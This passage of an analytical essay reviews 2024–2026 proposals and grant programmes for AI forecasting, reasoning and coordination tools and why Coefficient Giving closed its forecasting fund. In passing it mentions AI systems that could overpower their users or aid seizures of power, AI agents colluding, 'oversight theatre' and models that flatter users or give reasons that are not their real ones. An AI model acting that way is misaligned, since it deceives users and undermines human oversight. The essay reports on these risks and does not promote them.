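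Finally, people should prepare to help with automation by learning to use current tools, gaining expertise in important fields, and joining institutions that will need to automate well. Institutional support takes a long time to build, so Vaintrob thought this was one of the things people would most regret starting late.

The essay's boldest claim was that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this, and that the right share could rise above half. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* reports that its writer read the essay several times before a 2025 conference in London and was struck by the 30% figure. On the podcast, Vaintrob called the number loose and guessed that it implied at least a fivefold increase, depending on how one defines the work.

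One reader put the share closer to 5%. He expected politicians and businesses to want better forecasts and negotiation tools anyway. He thought specialists in existential risk should concentrate on automating research into AI safety and governance, where they have the most relevant data and expertise. One of the essay's writers replied that the aim was to get the tools earlier, even if a market for them would eventually appear. He added that the leading AI company would also have strong reasons to automate safety research, so commercial demand doesn't clearly favour either choice.

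Moorhouse raised a similar objection with Vaintrob, that a donor who funds a forecasting startup may displace an ordinary investor, who then puts the money into something unrelated. He also cited the bitter lesson as a reason to doubt specialised tools. Vaintrob agreed that both effects reduce the benefit. But she thought markets might take a while to adjust, and that a better treaty-negotiation tool could be very valuable even if it stayed ahead for only a month. Early tools might also have lasting effects by producing data or speeding up the research that leads to their successors.

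Her reply is more convincing for some tools than for others. Startups and AI companies improved short-range forecasting so quickly that a donor who funded one more general forecaster in 2025 probably changed little. A donor is more likely to make a difference by funding forecasts of a policy's effects, because fewer customers can tell whether those forecasts are good.

Another objection is that the work could speed up AI in general and leave less time to prepare. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says the effect depends on the tool. A negotiation tool is peripheral to AI research. It might attract investment to AI through hype, but it might also draw talented people away from more central work, so the net effect is probably very small. Automating one field of research, however, could help automate others, including AI research. In that case, the harm from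 having less time to prepare counts against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

Moorhouse also asked why they didn't concentrate on slowing down the dangerous applications. Vaintrob thought that had a place, but that speeding up good ones was usually easier and met less opposition. Almost everyone can support a better vaccine, but delaying medical research harms patients. A single team can also build a useful tool without anyone's agreement, whereas a delay fails if one developer carries on. She acknowledged that acting without agreement carries a risk, known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups can each release a technology and nine judge it harmful, the most optimistic one may release it anyway.

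### Related proposals

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse published the same month, explains why time could be so short. They argued that once AI can do most research, it might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Governments would then face new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power and questions about the rights of digital minds in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought people couldn't leave all of these problems to a future superintelligence, because some would arrive first. If they are right about the pace, each month of delay in a protective tool would matter much more than it does today. If progress is slower, markets and governments have more time to catch up, and the case for a special effort is weaker.

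The proposal also resembles defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put forward in 2023. Buterin wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. The "d" also stands for "decentralised", because he was wary of protection that depends on giving one authority more power. Vaintrob considered her proposal similar in spirit, but it covers only AI and prioritises existential risks over the general defence of society. The two approaches can therefore lead to different judgements about particular tools. For example, a system that lets governments monitor every large data centre might greatly reduce existential risk, but it would be hard to call decentralised.

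Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt called the broader field "differential AI development". It includes speeding up useful applications, slowing down risky ones, and favouring safer ways of building AI. For instance, a developer might choose an agent that works in written steps, which people can inspect, over one trained as a single opaque system. The choice could have lasting effects if others build on it, but competing with the approach that wealthy companies prefer may be very expensive.

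The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a narrower case in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He expected AI systems to speed up the research that makes AI more capable, with each advance helping to produce the next. Without comparable help for safety research, he thought disaster was likely, at least if making AI safe proves relatively hard and nobody greatly restrains the growth of capabilities. He therefore wanted people to try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. The best time to do this would be a "sweet spot" when AI systems can contribute a great deal to safety but can't yet overpower the people using them.

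A three-month lead may be enough to protect power companies if it gives them time to repair their software. In Carlsmith's case, the danger keeps growing, so safety work has to keep pace with each new generation of models or help restrain them. A single nine-month speed-up might soon stop mattering unless it also made later safety research faster.

### The adoption gap in the US government

All these plans fail if the people who need a tool don't use it. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published two weeks after the essay on AI tools, examined this problem in the US federal government. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would have to understand and regulate AI were further behind than the government as a whole.

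She attributed the delay to a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, poorly organised data and legal requirements. Incentives made the delay worse, since officials risk blame if a new system fails and get little reward if it saves money. She expected the gap to grow even if the government's lag stayed constant. If some measure of AI's usefulness doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, an agency that is always one year behind trails by 1 point, then 2, then 4.

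Vaintrob gave three reasons to speed up the government's adoption of AI. The government may otherwise be too slow to respond to a crisis caused by AI. Companies, or one part of the government with much better AI than the rest, could gain power at the expense of democratic oversight. And agencies that wait may have to adopt AI after a crisis, with less time for testing and possibly fewer suppliers. But moving too fast could let a supplier influence decisions, put unreliable systems in charge of serious matters, or encourage other countries to race. She therefore favoured measures that would make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying purchases of AI tools that the government has already vetted, and improving the government's data systems.

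A critical comment on *The AI Adoption Gap* questioned whether any of this would lead to better regulation. The critic thought officials lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence, and that depending on AI could make them less willing to restrict it. Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both. She thought undue influence would be worse if the government had no expertise of its own or relied on a single company. The critic also pointed out that she had offered no evidence for her claim that gradual adoption is much safer than rapid adoption. She said she was fairly confident in the claim but did not explain why.

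The objection is serious for the minister who must decide whether to restrict a dangerous model. If her department depends on the company that makes it, a restriction could disrupt her own staff's work. Using several suppliers would reduce this problem, unless she needed to restrict all of them.

Federal adoption has since accelerated. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the increase probably reflects clearer reporting rules, and the figures don't show whether the government is catching up with private companies. Large agencies accounted for 76% of the uses. Of the uses with a reported stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

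Safeguards have not kept up. Agencies had not provided all the required risk-management information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up in 2025 to cut waste, may also have made officials more reluctant to adopt AI. In *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, Brookings found that presenting AI as a way to reduce the workforce made an already difficult environment worse.

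In case adoption stayed slow, Vaintrob proposed preparing tools outside government, as well as teams of experts who could join agencies in an emergency. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that agencies would still have to approve, buy and learn to use those tools during the crisis, which might take as long as developing their own. Experts who had already worked with an agency could shorten the training, but the agency would still need approval and money. Brookings notes that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, which is twice the nine months gained in the power-grid illustration. A separate modernisation fund gives agencies more flexibility, although critics have complained about how much paperwork the application requires.

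## Fellowships, prizes and small grants, 2024 to 2026

People who build tools for ministries need money long before a ministry becomes a customer, and several small programmes provided it between 2024 and 2026. The first paid for essays, because hardly anyone had worked out what to build. Later ones paid for prototypes and reusable methods. Some funders wanted to reduce existential risk, while others cared mainly about free inquiry but backed similar tools.

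### An essay competition on wisdom and philosophy

In April 2024, Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes for writing on how AI might take over these kinds of thinking. He ran the competition with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He used "wisdom" to mean "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors", and "philosophy" to mean trying to work out answers that nobody can observe.

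His example of something smart but unwise was a plan in which each step follows cleverly from the one before, but which ends up working against its original goal. The minister's department could make this mistake. Her staff might restrict the dangerous model, then exempt security firms because they need it for defence, then the firms' contractors, then the contractors' suppliers. Each exemption would have a good reason, but by the end almost anyone could get the model.

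Cotton-Barratt worried that people and AI systems might act unwisely or make philosophical mistakes. A government might misjudge whether AI systems are conscious, for instance. He conceded that automating wisdom could turn out to be ordinary work on AI capabilities. But he thought some systems could be wiser than others of equal general ability, which would make automating wisdom at least partly a problem of differential development. He wasn't certain and asked entrants to analyse the point.

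The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges were Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit; Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AI systems make decisions; and the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley. They agreed more about which four entries were best than about how to rank them, so they dropped the planned $10,000 first prize and split $20,000 among the four. Ten runners-up got $500 each.

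Rudolf Laine received the most, $7,000, for essays that distinguish two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation searches through alternatives on the spot, as a chess player does when calculating moves. Amortised optimisation applies the results of past data and computation, as when an experienced player sees at a glance that a position is bad. Laine argued that much of wisdom is amortised, built up through experience and inherited culture. Such wisdom matters less when the world changes quickly, so AI could reduce the value of what people already know. He thought AI might help by simulating new situations, but would struggle to help people whose whole framing of a problem was wrong.

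Manley objected that inherited practice includes harmful customs copied out of superstition, as well as arrow designs that the maker has good reason to keep because many generations have refined them. Some ideas spread only because they are good at spreading, and he thought careful reasoning that others can inspect does more to separate wise judgements from unwise ones. He advised people to read Laine together with a runner-up, Oscar Delaney, who argued against making AI systems "wise" at all. Delaney saw wisdom as intuition that others must take on faith, and wanted early advanced AI to give justifications a person could check.

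Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for proposed definitions of philosophy and wisdom, which Saad and Nguyen told readers to approach very critically. Chris Leong won $4,000, partly for comparing four ways to produce a wise adviser:

- training it to imitate people whom the developer considers wise;
- optimising it directly with human demonstrations and feedback;
- working out what wisdom is and building a system on those principles;
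- showing decision-makers many wise sayings and stories in the hope that some of them help.

Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for proposing that people build datasets for skills such as noticing errors, breaking tasks down and spotting misleading statements. Nguyen thought this unoriginal but promising. Among the runners-up, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed AI advisers for government that would answer officials' questions and also questions they should have asked. The systems would start by summarising human experts and might eventually replace much of the expert discussion.

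In another runner-up entry, Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel suggested ways to improve "cross-context deduction", roughly a model's ability to draw a conclusion from premises it encountered in separate places, because they thought good philosophy requires it. Nguyen raised the usual concern about differential development, guessing that success would advance dangerous capabilities by more than the gain to philosophy justified.

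Afterwards, Saad was more convinced that grand theories of how to automate philosophy are extremely hard to produce, and more hopeful about datasets, tests and software that organises existing research. For example, one entrant, Richard Yetter Chappell, had proposed an AI-made map of philosophical debates that would show which objections nobody has answered. Another, Maximilian Noichl, had separately built a prototype that mapped some of the literature on AI. Manley also preferred tools that improve human thinking to AI systems that reach philosophical conclusions on people's behalf.

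Stuhlmüller was blunter in his criticism. He wanted work that develops the relevant concepts, reasons soundly and connects to experiments or working systems, and he thought the essays averaged between one and one and a half of these three. He added that no essay seemed to directly tackle some of the best questions in the announcement, especially in two of its four categories. One of those categories included the question of what proofs, audits or track records would let officials correctly trust an AI system's advice.

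### The Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) is a nonprofit that helps new organisations get started. In May 2025 its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks working on AI tools for epistemics and coordination. FLF described the programme as somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Applications were open for three weeks. The fellowship was to run from 14 July to 3 October, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from specialists. Fellows would explore possible applications, draw up roadmaps and build prototypes, then present their work to funders, including FLF. FLF said it might support some fellows afterwards or help them start organisations.

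FLF thought such tools "could be decisive in averting existential risk". It expected AI to change the world so quickly that leaders might become disoriented, misunderstand events or fail to agree on what to do. Better tools would help everyone follow events, make decisions they could endorse and act together. FLF claimed this would matter whether AI progress was gradual or sudden, so its case depends less on a particular forecast than the argument for gaining a few months before a known danger does.

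FLF also hoped that the tools would stop small cliques from exploiting larger groups that coordinate badly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had warned two months earlier that coordination tools could help a clique hold power. The same software could have either effect, depending largely on who gets it first and who finds it easier to use. A negotiating assistant is probably more useful at first to ten executives who already trust one another than to a million customers who have never met. A fellow who wanted the outcome FLF hoped for would therefore need to design for the customers from the start, for example by making it easy for strangers to join an agreement and check that others are keeping it.

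The announcement listed what fellows would do but not how the fellowship's success would be measured. Presenting to funders is a partial test, since a project that nobody will pay for is unlikely to survive. But funders who already believe in the field are easier to convince than a ministry's purchasing department.

After the fellowship, FLF concentrated on epistemic stacks. As FLF uses the term, an epistemic stack is a set of connected tools that show where a claim came from, how it relates to other claims and how far to believe it. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, which FLF researcher Oliver Sourbut co-wrote in December 2025, mentions the foundation's recent focus on the subject. Sourbut discussed a wider range of tools on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, including ones for collective fact-checking, scenario planning and better coordination, and in early 2026 he worked with Forethought on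 designs for several of them.

### FLF's 2026 competition

*Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, June 2026) announced a competition for ways of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases. FLF set aside about $200,000, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entrants had until 19 July and had to address three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people.

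COVID-19's origin is the hardest of the three to settle. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, who founded the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller debated it for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake. Two expert judges decided firmly in favour of a natural origin. But FLF notes that six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave answers spread over 23 orders of magnitude.

Bayesian analysis can easily produce such gaps. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is under one theory than under the other. Suppose five news reports claim that a foreign rival sells a model equivalent to the one the minister may restrict, and each report is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is true. An analyst who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 10 five times, or by 100,000. But if all five repeat one press release, they count as one piece of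 evidence, and the odds should rise only tenfold. Misjudging where the reports came from would make the odds 10,000 times too high, and a long dispute offers many chances to make this mistake.

FLF divided the work into three layers that would catch this kind of mistake. In the ingestion layer, software gathers the reports, the press release, the rival's documents and any independent tests, and extracts the claims from each. The structure layer records how the claims are related, so a reader can see that the five reports share one origin. In the assessment layer, a person or an AI system judges how much to believe and what to look into next. In this case, the sensible next step is to find someone who has tested the rival's model. Another official with a related question a year later can start from the same record instead of repeating the search.

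Physicists regard the black-hole question as closed, so a good system should show what their confidence depends on and where the argument is weakest. The question about eggs is vague, so much of the task is deciding which narrower questions to ask. FLF also planned to try the methods on further cases, which makes it harder to win with a system tuned to these three. It asked judges to consider whether an entry would help someone reason about the case, whether it would work on other subjects and improve as AI does, and whether it would let different teams build on one another's results.

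The judges had no ground truth for the COVID-19 case, and FLF said that the size of each award would reflect how much the entry impressed it. A knowledge base can impress a careful reader and still omit a crucial document. FLF could have tested some entries more rigorously by hiding a few sources, planting a false one and checking whether each system detected the changes.

FLF also hoped to use the winning methods in its own strategy, and suggested that good work could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. It estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would be offered further paid work. Having an organisation base decisions on a tool is more useful to its builder than another demonstration day, because the organisation will find out where the tool fails. But the schedule was tight, and one reader with experience using language models for factual research replied that 19 July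 was too soon for him.

### Cosmos, FIRE and the freedom to question

The Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and philosophy, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, started a $1 million programme in May 2025 for AI that promotes truth-seeking. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes their aim as AI that offers counter-arguments, prompts people to check evidence and protects their habit of asking questions. This aim does not depend on longtermism or on existential risk.

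Each winner got $1,000 to $10,000 and 90 days to build a prototype. Cosmos chose 27 projects from hundreds of applications in the first round and announced 24 more builders in the second, some on a general track for related subjects. The grants last about as long as FLF's fellowship but pay at most 40% of its lowest stipend, so they suit students or professors with another income better than people who would have to leave a job.

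Several of the projects address problems described earlier. *Martingale Training*, by the alignment researcher Tianyi Alex Qiu, tries to train models that avoid locking themselves into a belief. In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and a rational person's beliefs should behave this way. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that a restriction will work, new evidence might move her to 80% or 40%, but she can't expect it to raise her estimate on average. If a model starts at 60% and nearly always finishes at 75% after thinking for longer, it is probably just reinforcing its first opinion. Researchers can measure this drift without knowing the right answer, so the measure is useful for questions where feedback is slowest. A model can show no drift and still be wrong, for example by answering 50% to every question.

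Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists DeliberationBench in the second round. Paul de Font-Reaulx, Luke Hewitt and Maximilian Kroner Dale designed it to assess AI persuasion by comparing it with discussion among diverse people. Researchers need such a comparison because good arguments also change opinions, so a change in opinion doesn't by itself show that a chatbot has done anything wrong.

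Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of people support restricting the minister's model, and 60% do after discussing it with a varied group of citizens. If support also rises to about 60% among people who discuss it with an AI adviser, that is mildly reassuring. If it falls to 40%, someone should check whether what the adviser told them was slanted. The comparison is less useful if the human discussion was itself poor.

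Zaria Jalan's *Hydrangea* labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources. This is a narrower task than writing a Community Note, and easier to check, because anyone can compare the post with its source. It would flag a lobbyist's post that misquotes a safety test, but not one that quotes a bad test accurately or picks three favourable tests out of ten.

By the second announcement, some of the first winners had shared early prototypes, including writing tools that preserve the author's voice and ways for AI to take account of changes in language. Cosmos said it had backed more than 100 projects since the launch, but did not say how many people used them.

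### Foresight's calls

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, is interested in decentralised technology and explicitly concerned about existential risk. Its *Request for Proposals* includes a call for work on automating research and forecasting that partly resembles Finnveden's project list. Foresight is seeking past-casting tools, systems that automatically write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions, and forecasts with audit trails that an institution could use. It awards a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000.

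Its earlier grants paid for an open-source forecasting bot and research tools, and for a test of whether debate between different AI assistants makes forecasts more accurate. Another project used language models to judge how likely scientific findings are to replicate. Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus is among the grantees.

Another 2026 call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, covers coordination tools and offers grants of up to about $100,000. The deadline is 31 October. Foresight recognises the risk of collusion and manipulation, and wants proposals to include safeguards such as AI agents that monitor one another. It also wants evidence on when human control over a decision improves the result and when it is "oversight theatre", with nobody really in charge. A minister who signs whatever her adviser recommends would be an example.

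Foresight requires grantees to publish their code, data and outputs. Open publication lets outsiders inspect a tool and keeps one company from controlling it, but it also gives the tool to anyone who wants to use it for collusion. The benefits probably outweigh that risk for a fact-checker, but this is less clear for software that finds and organises potential allies.

| Programme | Funder | Sum | Dates | Explicit concern with existential risk? | Known results |
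|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy | Donors, through AI Impacts | $25,000 in total | April to July 2024 | Yes, among other concerns | 90 entries, 14 prizes |
| AI for Human Reasoning | FLF | $25,000–$50,000 per fellow | July to October 2025 | Yes | No known measure of the tools' use |
| Epistemic case studies | FLF | About $200,000 in total | June to July 2026 | No, though FLF's wider work has one | No winners known by early October 2026 |
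| AI x Truth-Seeking | Cosmos and FIRE | $1 million; $1,000–$10,000 each | From May 2025 | No | More than 100 projects backed, some early prototypes |
| Research and forecasting automation | Foresight | $10,000 to over $300,000 each | Quarterly deadlines | Yes | Forecasting bot, debate experiment and others |
| Coordination and accountability | Foresight | Typically $30,000–$100,000 each | Due 31 October 2026 | Yes | Applications open in early October 2026 |

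Many longtermists are concerned with existential risk, but that concern alone doesn't make a programme longtermist, since people also have reason to prevent a catastrophe for their own sake. The FLF and Foresight programmes most resemble what longtermists asked for, but Cosmos and FIRE paid for many similar tools without sharing the concern with existential risk. If a free-speech group will fund a tool that finds counter-arguments, a longtermist donor may do more good by funding a system that verifies agreements between states, which few others have a motive to build.

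AI companies can pay people more than any of these funders can. BusinessToday's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that Anthropic will pay fellows $100,000 to $167,000 for about four months' work from January 2027. That is roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a week, compared with about $2,100 to $4,200 for an FLF fellow. One track is for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others who will build tests and training environments for questions without a single checkable answer.

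It is close to what Recchia proposed for a $3,000 prize, and it supports Shulman's expectation that companies would pay for much of this work themselves. However, Anthropic wants the tests in order to improve Claude. A ministry choosing between Claude and a competitor needs tests that neither company has trained on, and no AI company has much reason to pay for those.

### What twelve weeks can show

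A prototype can show that a tool is feasible, roughly what it costs to run and whether a stranger can use it, which is useful when the idea existed only as an essay the year before. It provides little evidence about whether a ministry will adopt the tool, whether officials will then make better decisions, or whether someone else would have built it anyway.

Small funders can accept a high failure rate if they back enough projects. Suppose each prototype has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of becoming a tool that people still use two years later. If projects succeed or fail independently, a funder that backs 27 has a 56% chance of at least one success, and one that backs 100 has a 95% chance. A funder could learn the real success rate by contacting every grantee after two years, including those who gave up, which would cost very little compared with the grants.

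Twelve weeks is also long enough for a proper trial of some tools. The developer of a fact-checker could recruit 200 people, give half of them the tool and the other half an ordinary chatbot, and ask everyone to judge claims that researchers have already checked. Forecasting tools take longer to test. Suppose a team wants to know whether debate between AI assistants improves Brier scores, and the difference between scores with and without debate has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.03, the team needs about 200 independent questions. For an improvement of 0.01, it needs nearly 1,800. All of them have to resolve before the funding ends, which rules out the long-range questions that interest longtermists most.

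Even a successful trial's results go out of date, since a fact-checker that outperforms an ordinary chatbot in September may do worse than that chatbot's successor by Christmas. The developer would have to repeat the comparison with each new model, but a 12-week stipend will have ended by then.

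## The largest funder's forecasting programme, 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy could afford much larger and longer grants than the programmes that funded 12-week prototypes. It made forecasting an official focus area in early 2024, and by the end of 2025 it planned to spend up to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and reasoning. Less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced that it was winding down the programme.

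### A new focus area and its early critics

When Tereick announced the focus area on 19 February 2024, he wrote that his team didn't yet know which kinds of project were most promising and would probably fund several. The team also ran forecasting inside Open Philanthropy, where grantmakers had long made predictions about the main results of grants they approved, so it could learn from the organisation's own decisions.

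Some readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum were sceptical. One experienced forecaster thought that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had been worth much less than its AI safety grants. He thought the forecasting platforms it funded had little visible effect for their cost, and doubted that they had enough private influence to make up for this. He was most enthusiastic about AI products such as Elicit and FutureSearch, but worried that even a good AI forecaster wouldn't change beliefs tied to people's status and social circle, which may be the most important ones to change.

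Another reader asked who read the reports from INFER, a platform that Open Philanthropy had supported. The reader also asked whether the people writing INFER's questions knew which policies officials were considering, and whether they had regular contact with anyone senior. The volunteers who made the forecasts had no way of finding out, so they seldom discussed it.

By late 2025 the team had turned to AI tools. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals on the forum for using AI to improve human reasoning "in a structured and quantified way". Tereick and his colleague Javier Prieto wrote most of the call, with substantial input from Finnveden, and it includes several ideas from Finnveden's 2024 project list.

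Coefficient Giving's *AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning* set out to award about $8 million to $10 million. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $1 million and last six months to two years. At an average of $500,000, the money would fund 16 to 20 projects. The smallest typical grant was twice the largest stipend FLF had offered its fellows. Coefficient Giving expected the call to take up most of the team's grantmaking time until the end of January 2026.

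### What the call asked for

The call covered two areas, AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning. In forecasting, Coefficient wanted tools that make judgmental forecasts more accurate or more relevant. A forecast is relevant if it can guide a choice and concerns something that matters to many people. Coefficient gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which fails this test because it gives most people no clear reason to act differently.

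For example, suppose that restricting the dangerous model would cost the minister's country $100 million and halve the risk of an attack that would cost $2 billion. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk without it is above 10%. A new forecast that lowers that risk from 12% to 8% would therefore reverse the best choice, but a larger change, from 20% to 30%, would not.

Coefficient was therefore interested in more than AI systems that answer ready-made questions. It also wanted to fund:

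- tools that break a vague question, such as what the overall effect of a policy will be, into things that people can measure and forecast;
- tools that turn a written description into an explicit quantitative model, so that others can inspect and change its assumptions;
- better written explanations of forecasts, because a record of accuracy often isn't enough to convince officials;
- scenario planners, which describe possible events and decision points and might one day run a whole war game;
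- systems that generate questions for training and testing AI forecasters.

Anyone proposing another test of accuracy had to explain why it would improve on ForecastBench, the Metaculus tournaments and similar efforts. The funder was more open to tests of whether a tool's forecasts are relevant.

The case for funding sound reasoning was that AI companies might not fix errors that don't hurt sales. Coefficient expected them to stop their models from inventing court cases or academic papers, because such errors drive customers away. It thought that subtler errors and biases could survive, such as a model giving different answers to two versions of the same question or agreeing too readily with its user.

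In the call, Coefficient suggested several ways to measure these faults. Researchers could test whether people are better informed after talking to a model, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the reasons it gives are the ones behind its answers. Suppose an AI adviser recommends restricting the dangerous model and gives a failed safety test as its reason. The researchers change the result to a pass and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the failed test probably wasn't decisive. Coefficient preferred to fund evaluations if the researchers would publish accessible results and add new models as they appeared. It hoped AI companies would then compete to do well.

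It also wanted tools for particular tasks. A fact-tracer traces a claim back to its original source, and a fact-checker also judges whether the evidence supports the claim. An argument analyser separates a text into premises and conclusions and looks for mistakes. Another proposed tool would read a debate and suggest bets the two sides could make, turning a general disagreement into scorable predictions.

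The team was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, though it said this could change. In its call, the team expected AI forecasters to match the best human forecasters soon, perhaps before 2030 even without special training. Several systems had probably done so on ForecastBench by July 2026, so the case for funding another general forecaster weakened quickly. Tools for choosing the right question, or for checking an adviser's stated reasons, had less commercial backing.

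### How Coefficient planned to choose

Coefficient would judge proposals on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions if they did. Evidence of likely success included a realistic budget, relevant experience, and earlier successes with similar methods. The experience could be in machine learning, forecasting, or research on decisions, and Coefficient also valued people who had built an app with many users. It preferred nonprofits, so companies and individuals had to meet a higher standard.

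Applicants could show that a project might have an impact by explaining how it would improve forecasting or reasoning and why it was better than existing approaches. They could also show that they had worked with important decision-makers or that such people wanted the tool. A focus on global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and engineered pandemics, was also an advantage. But Coefficient expected only a minority of projects to address those risks directly, because it thought methods that improve reasoning in one field would often work in others.

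In the call, Coefficient told applicants that they didn't need to meet all these criteria, and that the two they could most easily do without were evidence of demand and a focus on catastrophic risks. This left room for tools that no ministry had thought of yet, but it also meant that Coefficient could fund a tool without knowing whether anyone who makes high-stakes decisions would use it.

### The closure

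Coefficient Giving extended the deadline from 30 January to 6 February 2026 and then stopped accepting applications. On 25 February it added a note to the call, announcing that it was winding down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

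Neither notice gives a reason for closing the fund, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published on 12 March, doesn't mention the closure. According to the letter, Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said the fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. If that is right, the call alone was meant to distribute between half and two-thirds as much as the fund gave in all of 2025. The call's page lists no winners, so applicants and other donors can't use it to find out which of the proposed tools Coefficient funded.

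The same commenter thought the change could make forecasting grants more useful, because each would presumably have to meet the standards that another fund applies to its other grants. For example, AI forecasting would compete with safety research for money. This would test whether forecasting helps with a particular problem, but a general tool for better reasoning might do badly because its benefits are spread over many fields. Broad attempts to improve the future have long had this difficulty, and moving the money between funds doesn't remove it.

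### Is forecasting overrated?

In spring 2026, after the wind-down became public, a forecaster argued in a forum post that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting altogether. He had been ranked first on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year and had made a five-figure sum on a real-money market. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

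He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute and millions each on Metaculus, forecasting tool developers and several other groups. He expected to see important decisions that were clearly better because of a forecast, and he saw hardly any. Donors to other causes could point to cage-free hens or lives saved from malaria. He argued that donors who accept many failures in the hope of a few huge successes must also stop when the successes don't come.

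He attributed this to people starting with a tool and then looking for problems it could solve, as blockchain enthusiasts had done. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions. Instead, donors paid for platforms and software. He also thought the fun of forecasting was a danger, because someone who spends an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge when they have mostly played a game.

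The $100 million is the author's rough estimate, and he didn't publish a full breakdown. His comparison with malaria also puts forecasting at a disadvantage, because researchers can count deaths in places with and without bed nets but can't observe what a minister would have decided without a forecast. His point about where the money goes is stronger. Startups such as Mantic have since found government customers, which suggests that some officials want forecasts enough to pay for them, but doesn't show that the forecasts improved decisions.

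The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied at length. He first disclosed that he had co-founded the institute with Tetlock and others, and that its funding was among the things the post attacked. He shared many of the post's concerns but was more positive about what forecasting had achieved and could achieve.

He said that the institute had advised senior US national security officials, and that its research had informed both AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and research at British and American agencies. Most of the details were confidential, which is plausible because companies and governments rarely publish the advice they receive. But an adviser whose work was ignored could also claim confidential influence, so outsiders should give the claim little weight. The chief executive said that the institute shows its case studies to its funders and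 asks them to judge the value. Funders can check more than the public can, but they may also want to believe that their grants worked.

His public evidence mostly showed that the institute's work gets attention. Major reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report, cite it, as do leading newspapers. The institute has also presented to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. Influential people therefore come across its forecasts, but they may not act on them.

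One public example did concern a particular decision, Coefficient's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The chief executive said that these findings partly inspired the call, and Coefficient's public account of it cites the tournament. This is good evidence that a forecast influenced a funder. However, Coefficient already supported the institute and was keen on forecasting, so the example gives little indication of what a sceptical ministry would do.

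The chief executive thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data for everyone, such as Our World in Data. Their benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure. Governments and donors spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so he considered it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations are accurate. But he admitted that most attempts to evaluate think tanks had disappointed him. The comparison explains why proof of benefit is scarce, but donors still have to make funding decisions without it.

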